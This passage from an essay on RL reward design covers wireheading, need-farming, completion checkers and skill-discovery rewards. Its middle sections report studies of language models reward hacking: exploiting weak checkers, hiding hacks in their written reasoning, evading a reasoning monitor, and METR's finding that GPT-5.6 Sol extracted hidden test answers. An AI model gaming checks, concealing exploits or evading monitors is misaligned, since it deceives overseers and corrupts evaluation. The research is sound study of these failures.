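One of the seven actions, "done", has no effect in either task. In the main experiment, Metoyer made it set all three needs to 0. An agent that takes this action on the first step collects nearly all of the 0.75 without exploring, grasping or opening anything. This is a case of wireheading, because the agent changes the numbers that go into the reward formula while the formula stays the same.

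Neglecting or resetting its needs has no other effect on an agent when those needs are only numbers. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), by contrast, unmet needs make it harder for the agent to look after itself. A false reading of those needs would eventually have consequences for such an agent, though Metoyer did not test this.

The two main controls were agents with the same needs but a "done" action that did nothing, and agents trained on the task reward alone. The table gives the number of seeds solved out of 20.

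| Task | Need growth per step | Advantages normalised | With reset | Without reset | Task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 | 20 | 20 |

(The task-only agents have no needs, so one set of 20 runs serves for both growth rates.)

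Across the four DoorKey settings, agents with the reset solved 2 of 80 seeds, and agents without it solved 71. In KeyCorridor, they solved 0 of 20 and 20 of 20, respectively. With normalised advantages in DoorKey, agents did worse with a satisfaction signal they could fill by themselves than with the task reward alone, which was enough to solve 11 of 20 seeds. Without normalisation, neither group solved any seeds, so it is unclear from that comparison whether the signal did harm.

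The failed agents' policies stayed close to uniform, as if they had hardly learned which action to choose. In DoorKey, the median entropies of their choices were between 1.84 and 1.94 nats, compared with 1.95 for a uniform choice among seven actions. They pressed "done" on a minority of steps: 6% or 10% at growth 1/160, depending on normalisation, and 27% or 19% at 1/40, compared with 14% for a uniform policy. They got the key in 73–92% of episodes and opened the door in 14–17%, and their episodes ran almost to the time limit.

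Their needs, however, stayed low. When Metoyer replayed the finished policies on 200 DoorKey layouts, their average drive was 0.018–0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start. The policies collected 93–96% of the maximum satisfaction reward.

### Solving was still the best policy

These agents favored pressing the button over solving the task, even though solving the task gave more reward. An agent that doesn't reach the goal gets no task reward, so its total for the episode can't exceed 0.75, however often it presses the button. A typical shortest solution in DoorKey takes 17 steps and gives a task reward of 0.976, or 0.83 after discounting. That exceeds 0.75 even without any reward for relieving a need.

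Growing needs could still reduce the return from walking to the goal. To check this, Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts per task and replayed it with the full reward. At the growth rates where agents had the reset, every layout had a solution that returned well above 0.75. The best solutions in DoorKey returned at least 1.46 and used the reset once or twice on the way. The failed agents got returns of about 0.7, less than half as much.

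The optimal policy on these layouts therefore wireheads a little and still solves the task. In a simpler 7×5 grid, where Metoyer could compute the optimal policy exactly, that policy pressed the button once at growth 1/160 and twice at 1/40. This added only 0.012 and 0.048, respectively, to the most the agent could earn without the button. The ceiling had removed any incentive to abandon the task, as expected from the argument for bounded objectives, but PPO never learned the optimal policy.

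Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses "done" about 91 times in a 640-step episode. That keeps all its needs near 0, so it collects most of the satisfaction reward before it has learned anything. After that, it mostly learns from this reward when to press. Each press is also rewarded immediately, whereas the goal reward is rare, and in normalised batches the frequent small rewards may set the scale on which PPO measures the occasional success. Nearly all the agents did reach the goal by chance, usually early in training. Of the 77 seeds that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before getting worse.

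Constant relief also removes the hints that the reward would otherwise give. In the table at the start of this section, the first pick-up earns 0.25. If the agent last pressed the button seven steps ago and needs grow by 1/160 a step, its need to grasp is about 0.044, and picking up the key earns only 0.002. The loss of hints can't be the whole cause, because agents trained on the task reward alone, with no hints, solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds.

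The results come from a single-author preprint covering two small grids and one learning method with nearly the same settings. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO is rewarded for keeping its choices varied, which may matter a great deal when the failed policies are nearly uniform. Metoyer also worked out the ceiling and checked the layouts after the experiments. Those checks assume that the agent can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only part of it. The difference between 2 and 71 solved seeds is much too large to be chance. Whether other learners would fail in the same way is unknown.

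### Charging for each press

Metoyer then made the agent pay for using the reset, in DoorKey with growth at 1/160 and normalised advantages.

| Cost per press | Seeds solved (of 20) | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 22 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents again learned the task in every seed, although more slowly than agents without a reset action. In the small grid, the optimal policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Learning recovered somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, possibly near that threshold, but Metoyer tested no penalties in between.

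Before running this experiment, Metoyer predicted that a cost of 0.1 would not be enough and that only 3 of 20 seeds would solve the task. The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses, including this one. Metoyer fixed the predictions before each round of tests and reports the failures along with the successes, which makes the positive results more credible. However, readers have to rely on Metoyer's account of when the predictions were written.

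The penalty works only if the designer knows that the reset exists and can detect every use of it, and a designer who can do that could probably disable the reset instead.

### Needs that refill, and the leaking jar

An agent can also exploit the satisfaction reward without a reset action. In DoorKey, it can drop the key and pick it up again, and the second pick-up is rewarded if its need to grasp has grown back. Metoyer counted a seed as farming if the agent failed to solve the task and averaged more than five rewarded repeats per episode at the end of training. With normalised advantages, more seeds counted as farming when needs grew back faster.

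| Need growth per step | Farming seeds |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

Even at 1/20, the fastest growth rate in the experiments, the farmers' average reward from needs was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. This reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, so a reward of −1.27 means that the drive rose from 0.75 to 2.02. The farmers kept their need to grasp low, but their needs to explore and to open doors rose almost to the maximum of 1. On the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, no farming policy received as much reward as the best solution.

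A single repeat can be worthwhile, however, and the mistake was to keep repeating instead of going to the goal. When needs grew at 1/20, walking straight to the goal returned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way raised the lowest return to 0.97, and the best solution Metoyer found included this detour on 199 layouts.

Callicles defended the life of the man with leaking jars by counting only what flows in. Drive-reduction reward also subtracts what leaks out, so an agent that maximises it gains nothing from a bigger leak. Metoyer's farmers still ended up much like that man, refilling one jar while the other two ran dry, and more of them did this as the leak grew.

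Why they did this is unclear. Metoyer suspected that farming becomes a habit before the agent has found the goal, and tested this by starting some agents in the goal's room early in training. The head start made no difference, with 10 of 20 seeds farming, compared with 9 of 20 without it. Turning normalisation off ended the farming at growth 1/40 (0 of 20 seeds), but agents with only the task reward then failed to learn DoorKey at all.

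Metoyer expected farming in KeyCorridor too but found none, even at growth 1/20. The agents went through a phase of repeated pick-ups, with a median peak of about 28 per episode at that rate, but they stopped and every seed solved the task. KeyCorridor was the easier task for these agents. Its definition of opening was also stricter, since only opening the locked door relieved the need, whereas in DoorKey closing the door did too. Metoyer did not test either difference separately.

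Needs that grew back did not help the agents learn DoorKey either. Agents whose needs never grew back first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for agents whose needs grew at 1/160. Metoyer concluded that the benefit came from rewarding the agents once for the key and once for the door, two steps that a person had already marked as useful.

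## Reward for finishing the task

A designer can also reward an agent only for finishing the task, not for meeting needs or completing intermediate steps. This requires a program that checks whether the task is finished.

### Turning completion into a number

In a grid world, the program that checks whether the agent has finished the task can be a *goal test*, which compares the current state with a description of the goal, such as "the agent is in cell 5". For coding tasks, designers mostly use *unit tests*, each of which runs the agent's code on an input and compares the output with the correct output. For a maths question, an *answer checker* finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with a stored answer.

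Small choices in these programs affect what counts as success. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) lists ways to make loose checkers stricter. An answer checker can require a marker before the final answer and reject text that contradicts itself. A code checker can add hidden tests and stop accepting text that the submitted code merely prints.

Most checkers return 1 or 0, but the MiniGrid reward in Metoyer's experiments also depends on speed. An agent that finishes at step *t* of at most *T* earns 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calculates this reward for two routes through DoorKey-8x8, where *T* is 640. A direct route of 18 steps earns 0.9747, and a route of 28 steps earns 0.9606. Success on the last step still earns 0.1, so finishing late always earns more than not finishing.

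The ten extra steps reduce the reward by only 0.014. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces it by about 0.08 for the same delay, so in practice most of the agent's incentive to finish quickly comes from discounting. The reduction per step also varies between tasks, from 0.0014 in DoorKey-8x8 to 0.0033 in KeyCorridorS3R1, which has a shorter time limit.

The grid doesn't show how many steps have passed, so under this formula two situations that look identical can lead to different rewards. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) avoids this technical flaw by subtracting 1 for every step and adding *T* at the goal.

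### What completion reward gets right

A reward for the result leaves the agent free to choose the means. A well-known example is AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained to win games of Go. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 by David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers. On move 37, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line. Go players learn to play that move only on the third or fourth line, so a reward for orthodox technique would have discouraged it. Some thought the operator had made a mistake, but Silver credits the move with winning the game.

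AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained by playing itself for 40 days. Silver recalls that it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of its own. Professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's openings.

Completion reward also ends with the task. The agent in the corridor gets nothing for dropping the key and picking it up again, and the detour delays the only reward it can get. The designer doesn't have to work out which abilities matter or how much to reward each one.

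### No signal before the first success

Random actions rarely found even the six-step route in the corridor, and the odds fall quickly as the route gets longer. If only one sequence of ten actions works and each step offers seven actions, an agent choosing at random succeeds on average once in 7¹⁰ tries, or about 282 million, which would take more than three days at a thousand tries a second. With an eleventh step, it would need nearly two billion tries.

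Researchers call a reward *sparse* when the agent receives it in very few situations. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the documentation page for the DoorKey task, sparse reward makes the task difficult for classical reinforcement learning.

The calculation exaggerates the problem for most real tasks, because many sequences work and an agent may have hundreds of steps to find one by chance. Metoyer's agents that received only the task reward still learned DoorKey in more than half of their runs.

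Language models start out much better than random, but they have the same problem on tasks they almost always fail. Many developers train them with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model attempts a task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 attempts passes, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

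One remedy is to reward progress towards the goal. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) adds 0.2 for picking up the key in DoorKey, 0.4 for unlocking the door, and small rewards for moving towards the current target. This helps only if the designer already knows the right steps, and it takes away some of the freedom that let AlphaGo surprise people. Other designers add exploration bonuses or reward language models for individual reasoning steps.

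### Passing the check without doing the task

GRPO calculates the advantage the same way however an attempt passes. If 15 legitimate attempts fail and one passes by exploiting a flaw in the checker, that one gets the advantage of 3.87. Sparse reward therefore makes reward hacking more likely, since a hack may be the only attempt that earns a reward on a hard task.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 256 coding tasks with weaknesses in their checkers. A separate auditor, hidden from the training process, judged whether each solution was correct. Hacking the checkers was rare for the first 50 training steps and rose sharply around step 72. In the last ten of the 160 steps, 66% of attempts were hacks. The model was also given eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks. It solved 24.2% of them honestly at least once before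 this training and 21.7% afterwards, which is no measurable change.

The model's earlier training included 3,000 examples with hacking and 8,000 without. The experiment therefore shows how outcome reward amplifies a hack the model has already learned, but not how a model would develop one without such examples.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems. A weak checker supplied the reward, and a strict one measured the results without affecting training. When the instructions described the weak checker's weaknesses, instead of giving examples, all four models passed the weak checker more often, while their pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Forbidding the hacks delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them.

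In a second setting, the models had read about the weaknesses in documents during earlier training, and their instructions didn't mention hacking. All four again learned to hack. Although Hu and colleagues had not rewarded concealment, the models' written reasoning hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for two models and nearly all cases for the other two.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested for this problem in 13 models that companies have released. The tasks covered data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. Each task offered an honest solution as well as shortcuts, such as reading answers left nearby, skipping required steps or changing the measurement code. Thaman recorded separately whether a model succeeded and whether it took a shortcut.

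The closest comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on imitating examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1–2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, took them in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%).

Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat any finding from a single model family as specific to that family. The breakdown by task type is also somewhat suspect. Thaman reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in each of the four types, but each type has ten six-step instances, so even a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%.

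Other companies' models showed a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o took shortcuts in 0.9% of runs, and its reasoning models did so in 6.8% to 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, took none on the standard tasks, so outcome reward evidently doesn't always lead to a high rate of shortcuts.

All 13 models used exploits more often on harder tasks, although the available shortcuts stayed the same. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 0 to 1.8%. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes complicated enough relative to the shortcut.

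Thaman's rates depend on rules that classify each run afterwards. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) simplified detection by planting opportunities to cheat. They gave language models text games and a simulated set of files, and hid things in them such as the game's solution or buggy source code. A program records whenever the agent opens the solution or uses the bug.

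Across 21 games, 12 models hacked in an average of 17.2% of runs, each consisting of three games in a row. Individual models' averages ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. Models exploited planted bugs most often (34.8%) and used hidden solutions less often (12.7%). In separate tests on five models, hacking mostly increased with difficulty, and explicit prohibitions again reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Models that hacked once in a series of games almost always hacked again.

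Some of these hacks may be innocent. The main instructions didn't forbid looking at other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the program counts opening a hidden solution as a hack even if the agent was only exploring. They also did not train the models on these games, so the results show how existing models behave when they have a chance to hack, but not how much of that behaviour comes from outcome reward.

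Cheating also makes it difficult to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. METR reports results as a *50% time horizon*, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. It sometimes extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

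| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also notes that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

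### Qualities that nobody measured

An agent can also pass a working checker without cheating and still do the job badly. Suppose the designer of DoorKey wants the agent to shut the door behind it. That takes five extra steps (two turns, closing the door and two turns back), which reduce the reward by 0.007 under the MiniGrid formula and earn nothing, so the optimal policy leaves the door open. It likewise neglects any other unmeasured quality that takes extra time, and rewarding speed makes the neglect worse.

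Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter. It could learn to put things in the wrong cupboards or under tables. The checker correctly measures visible clutter, but the owner wanted everything in its place.

There is less direct evidence of this failure, because detecting neglect requires measuring the neglected quality separately. Hu and colleagues' experiment contains one instance. Some programs by two of their models passed even the strict checker, but mostly because the models had hard-coded the expected answers to the test cases. Those hard-coded programs produced the correct outputs without solving the general problem.

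A checker that tests only the result can't measure how the agent reached it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that fix a bug by retrieving the original developers' fix. The code passes its tests because it works, but if the purpose was to train an agent to find and repair bugs, the reward has reinforced retrieving fixes instead.

### Lack, stopping and substitution

Completion reward requires an unfinished task. Only the finished product counts, as in Aristotle's example of building a temple, so an agent that performs perfectly until it fails at the last step receives no reward.

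Task-completion reward also gives the agent a reason to stop, which exercise reward in the corridor did not, but this depends on who controls the next task. In an episodic task, the designer resets the world after each success. But a household robot that is rewarded for every mug it puts away, and can take mugs out again, has a reason to undo its work and farm completions, much as the corridor agent farmed pick-ups.

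An agent can get a completion reward without doing the competent work the reward is supposed to indicate. Aristotle tied the musical person's pleasure to being musical, but a passing test is connected to programming ability only through the test's design. Completion reward has this weakness, and also its main strength, because the checker disregards the agent's method. It can therefore reward an original move in Go, but also code that passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it.

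### How much better checkers help

Defenders of completion reward can reply that these are faults in particular checkers, which designers can fix. Thaman tested this by restricting file access, checking steps explicitly, varying intermediate outputs and protecting the grading code. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), because honest solutions were already available.

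*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, tries to prevent agents from earning the reward without doing the task. Its checker rebuilds the agent's program from source, runs it without access to the expected answers, and gives a score of zero if fewer tests run than expected. Some public tests also have modified versions whose answers the agent has never seen, so it can't pass them with memorised answers.

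Language models can help people find weaknesses in checkers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that weaker models can improve checkers enough that attacks by stronger models succeed less often. However, *The Verification Horizon* warns that protection added before training is not enough, because agents may find new shortcuts as they improve.

Lu and colleagues therefore repaired checkers during training. An attempt that exploits a weakness in a checker keeps its reward, so the agent gains nothing by hiding what it did. A larger model then proposes a repair, which takes effect only if it leaves the task's specification intact, makes the exploit fail and still lets known good solutions pass. The version in the table also applies each repair to similar tasks.

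| Response to a suspected hack | Hacks during training | New tasks solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalise it, judging by reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalise it, judging by how the code runs | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignore the attempt | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the checker | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Removing tasks left only 5 of the 256 in training. When a monitor read the model's reasoning and penalised hacks, the model learned to evade it, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of hacks. Two simpler responses stopped nearly all hacking without repairing anything. The model learned more with repair, but the lead over ignoring hacking attempts is modest (p = 0.043) and comes from 120 tasks with one small model.

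These results answer much of the objection about fooled checkers. They are less of an answer to the objection about neglected qualities, because a repaired checker can only enforce a specification that someone has written. Stricter checking can also make reward sparser, because attempts that used to pass falsely now score zero. If the agent can't yet do the task without exploiting the checker, all 16 attempts score zero again. Lu and colleagues' model could already solve about a quarter of the new tasks within eight attempts, so it had real successes to learn from once false passes were no longer rewarded.

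## Reward for using a recognisable skill

The agent has a set of numbered skills and earns reward when a second neural network can identify, from the states the agent reaches, which skill is in use. Of the existing formulas, this one comes closest to rewarding the exercise of a capacity, whereas a completion checker scores the result regardless of which ability produced it.

### Draw a skill, act, recognise it

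Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained agents this way. In their method, VIC, each skill is a policy that also decides when to stop. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a skill *z* with probability *p(z)*, which can depend on the starting state.
2. Follow it until it stops.
3. Show the first and last states to the second network, the *discriminator*, which gives each skill a probability *q*.
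4. Pay the agent according to the probability for the skill it really used.
5. Adjust the discriminator towards the right answer, the policy towards higher reward, and *p(z)* towards the skills that paid well.

The reward in step 4 is

$$r = \ln q(z \mid \text{states}) - \ln p(z)$$

Suppose there are four skills and the agent draws each with probability 1/4. Then −ln *p(z)* is always ln 4, or 1.39.

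| Probability the discriminator gives to the right skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.05 | −1.61 |

The average reward can't exceed the mutual information between the skill and the states, and it equals it when the discriminator's probabilities are accurate. The maximum of ln 4 nats equals 2 bits.

The reward doesn't depend on the agent relieving a need, because nothing in the formula has to run low before the agent can earn 1.39, and earning it once doesn't reduce what the next attempt can earn. There is no final goal either, because the designer never specifies which states belong to skill 3. Training determines that, and any assignment gives the same reward if the skills end in different places. Unlike the corridor's reward for picking up the key, this reward passes Berlyne's test of intrinsic motivation, since it depends only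 on comparing a skill's number with a prediction of that number.

Gregor and colleagues gave an agent 30 skills in a grid world where a random push followed one step in five. They drew the skills equally often, so the maximum reward was ln 30, or 3.4. The agent learned to navigate to a separate small area with each skill. In a second grid, only left and right worked on half of the cells and only up and down on the other half, and a wrong move sent the agent to a corner that was hard to leave. Valid moves sometimes failed too, so an agent that committed to a fixed sequence of moves soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. With VIC, the agent's skills could react to what it saw, and it learned to cross the grid safely.

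VIC gives little reward to a skill that reaches a new state, because the discriminator has not yet learned to connect that state with the skill. In the four-skill example, an agent that leaves a familiar corner for a new state sees its reward fall from 1.39 to 0 or less. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) concludes that the reward discourages exploration.

### What DIAYN's agents learned

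Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, changed VIC in three ways and applied it to simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, rewards the agent at every step instead of only at the end, and always draws skills with equal probability. It also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while keeping each skill recognisable. This should push skills apart, since random movement near states that another skill visits would make the two hard to distinguish.

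Sampling all skills with equal probability keeps the agent from collapsing onto a few of them. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the skill distribution *p(z)* adapt as in VIC, the agent sampled the already distinct skills more often, and those skills got most of the practice. The effective number of skills in use fell by a factor of ten.

When skills are drawn with equal probability, −ln *p(z)* is a constant, but it affects whether the agent gains by continuing the episode. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the right skill, ln *q* alone gives a reward of −0.11 per step, and an agent that could end the episode by falling over would gain by doing so at once. Adding −ln *p(z)*, which is 1.39 for four skills, raises the reward to 1.28 per step, so the agent gains by staying upright and never has a reason to end the episode.

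Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on three simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop both ways and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk in curves. None of these agents received a reward for moving, yet some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard reward for hopping forward. Algorithms trained on that reward usually score 1,000 to 3,000.

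The skills also helped with later tasks. On all three bodies, agents that started from their best DIAYN skill learned the standard task faster than agents that started from scratch, although this comparison leaves out the training needed to learn the skills. In another test, a controller repeatedly chose a skill and let it run for a fixed number of steps. The cheetah learned to jump hurdles in this way, and the ant learned to visit five waypoints in order, with a reward of 1 for each. Three learning methods without skills did worse on both tasks. The ant improved further when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass, a restriction that builds in a person's knowledge that location matters.

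### Why small differences are enough

Someone with four skills to signal could earn full reward by holding up one, two, three or four fingers. In the corridor, under VIC's version of the reward, four skills could end in cell 1, cell 2, cell 3, and cell 2 with the key in hand. Each would earn 1.39, and the agent would never open the door. Opening it would increase the reward only if the agent had a fifth skill that needed its own end state, which would raise the maximum to ln 5, or 1.61. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that the designer has to fix the number of skills in advance.

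The size of the difference between skills doesn't affect the reward, because the discriminator can magnify it. If four skills bend a robot's knee by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 radians, a network that multiplies the angle by 100 recovers the skill's number. Mutual information stays the same under such a rescaling, so the reward is as high as for four skills that end many metres apart. The reward doesn't favour running over bending a knee, which is much easier to learn.

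Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference in states is enough to tell skills apart, and they relied on random action to spread the skills out, but this does not seem to be enough. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained DIAYN with a learning algorithm that also favours random action, and the ant learned to take up postures without travelling. On both the ant and the half-cheetah, DIAYN's skills ended closer to their starting state than an untrained policy acting at random did. This follows from the reward, because a still body is easier to recognise than a moving one.

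Park and colleagues used the half-cheetah's DIAYN skills to jump hurdles, as Eysenbach and colleagues had done, and scores were lower after 2 million episodes of skill training than after 500,000. The 2018 agents may have run and hopped partly because they were at an earlier stage of training, before their skills had settled into something easier to recognise, though other settings differed too. If so, an optimal policy would not have kept the behaviour that made DIAYN attractive.

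### Paying for distance

LSD, the method that Park and colleagues proposed, starts from a version of the reward in which a skill *z* is an arrow instead of a number. A network φ turns each state into a point on a map, and the discriminator's score depends on how closely the agent's movement on the map matches the arrow:

$$-\tfrac12\lVert z-(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\rVert^2=(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))\cdot z-\tfrac12\lVert\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert^2+\text{const}$$

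The first term on the right pays for moving in the arrow's direction, and the second penalises moving far. LSD keeps the first and drops the second. To prevent φ from magnifying small differences, it adds a rule that two states can't be further apart on the map than they are in reality. The agent then has to travel to earn more. The reward for each step is

$$r=(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))\cdot z$$

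With an arrow of (1, 0), a step that moves the agent by (0.5, 0) on the map earns 0.5, a sideways step earns 0, and reversing the first step earns −0.5. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the agent's net movement along the arrow, so walking back and forth earns nothing overall. Rewards for reducing drive similarly add up to the starting drive minus the final drive.

LSD also has a loophole when the designer wants a fixed list of skills, because the agent can earn reward without learning distinct ones. Suppose each of four skills has a code with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. If every skill leads to the same distant place and the map records that distance *d* in the first position, skill 1 earns *d* and the others earn nothing, so the agent earns *d*/4 on average. Park and colleagues replaced each 0 with −1/3, so that the other three skills each lose *d*/3 and cancel the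 first skill's gain.

With 16 skills, the ant learned five ways of moving about, six of rotating, two of flipping and three poses. On both the ant and a humanoid, LSD's skills also covered more ground than those of six earlier methods. In a simpler test, the agent was a point that could move up to one unit per step along each axis. It had to reach a random goal within 100 steps using its existing skills, with no further training.

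| Goals lie within | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN with position hidden from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| ±20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| ±40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| ±80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The numbers are shares of goals reached, averaged over eight runs. In this test, LSD's skills still worked far from where the agent had practised them, while DIAYN's mostly didn't. The test doesn't show that agents can learn harder movements with LSD, because moving is trivial for a point.

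LSD needs a sensible measure of distance between states, and camera images don't provide one. A flickering light can change more pixels than a walk across the room. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, kept LSD's reward but measured distance in time, as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. In practice, this means a single step can't move the agent more than 1 on the map.

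In the corridor, cell 4 is three cells from the start but five steps away, because the agent also has to pick up the key and open the door. Under METRA, with an arrow of length 1, a skill that ends in cell 2 can earn at most 1, while a skill that ends in cell 4 can earn up to 5. Unlike DIAYN, METRA therefore gives the agent a reason to open the door.

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and tasks. Two of the robots, a quadruped and a humanoid, had only camera images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the floor was coloured so that the images revealed the robot's location. METRA was the only method that learned to move around with either robot, and it did so in all eight runs. It also did best on all five tests of reaching a given goal without further training.

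Steps are only a rough measure of difficulty, though. An agent earns as much for a long walk down an empty passage as for an equally long route through locked doors, and a robot earns almost nothing for a difficult balancing act that leaves it where it started.

### Improvements since METRA

Later work suggests that recognisability was only part of the problem. CSF, the method in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), trains its map with a mutual-information objective and drops METRA's constraint on distance, but still rewards the agent for moving across that map in the skill's direction. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) treats METRA and CSF as the state of the art and reports two faults in methods of this kind.

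One problem is that the meaning of a skill drifts. Agents learn partly from recordings of old episodes, but the map changes during training, so an arrow that once meant "walk left" may now mean something else. GenDa relabels each old episode with an arrow pointing in the direction the agent moved on the current map. An extra term spreads the arrows out, since otherwise the map could shrink to a small region where every episode fits its label.

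A skill may also work only where the agent learned it. When Park, Oh and colleagues moved an ant trained with METRA to a different starting position, the same arrow no longer produced the same path. GenDa hides from the policy whatever the map already records, mostly location, and leaves it with information such as the position of the legs. According to its developers, GenDa covered the most ground in every environment they tested, with four runs each. They also report that it learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and fish, on which METRA, CSF, DIAYN and another older method failed. An independent test of usefulness would be more convincing, because the developers made these comparisons themselves and distance-based rewards encourage coverage.

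*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) changes the incentive to go as far as possible. In its variant of METRA's reward, the length of the arrow sets a speed:

$$r=\frac{1}{1+\sigma\lVert(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))-z\rVert^2}$$

With σ = 1 and an arrow of length 0.5, a step that matches the arrow earns a reward of 1. Standing still or moving twice as fast earns 0.8.

Many other recent methods add outside guidance about which differences matter. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds in the symmetries of space, and *SCALAR* (2026) has a language model propose skills relevant to the task. For leaping and climbing, *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) uses DIAYN or METRA only to help a robot explore while it learns a set task. An agent called Wayfarer, in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), learns its skills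 and its task together instead of practising skills first. (The idea has also reached language models, in *UpSkill* (2026), which uses it to make a model's answers more varied.)

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) concludes from five such methods that mutual information separates behaviour into distinct skills a controller can select, but that useful behaviour depends on another source, such as recorded motions, a task reward or, in its own method, competitive games. DIAYN's results fit this view, since its ant did better when the discriminator was restricted to location.

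### How well it matches the exercise of a capacity

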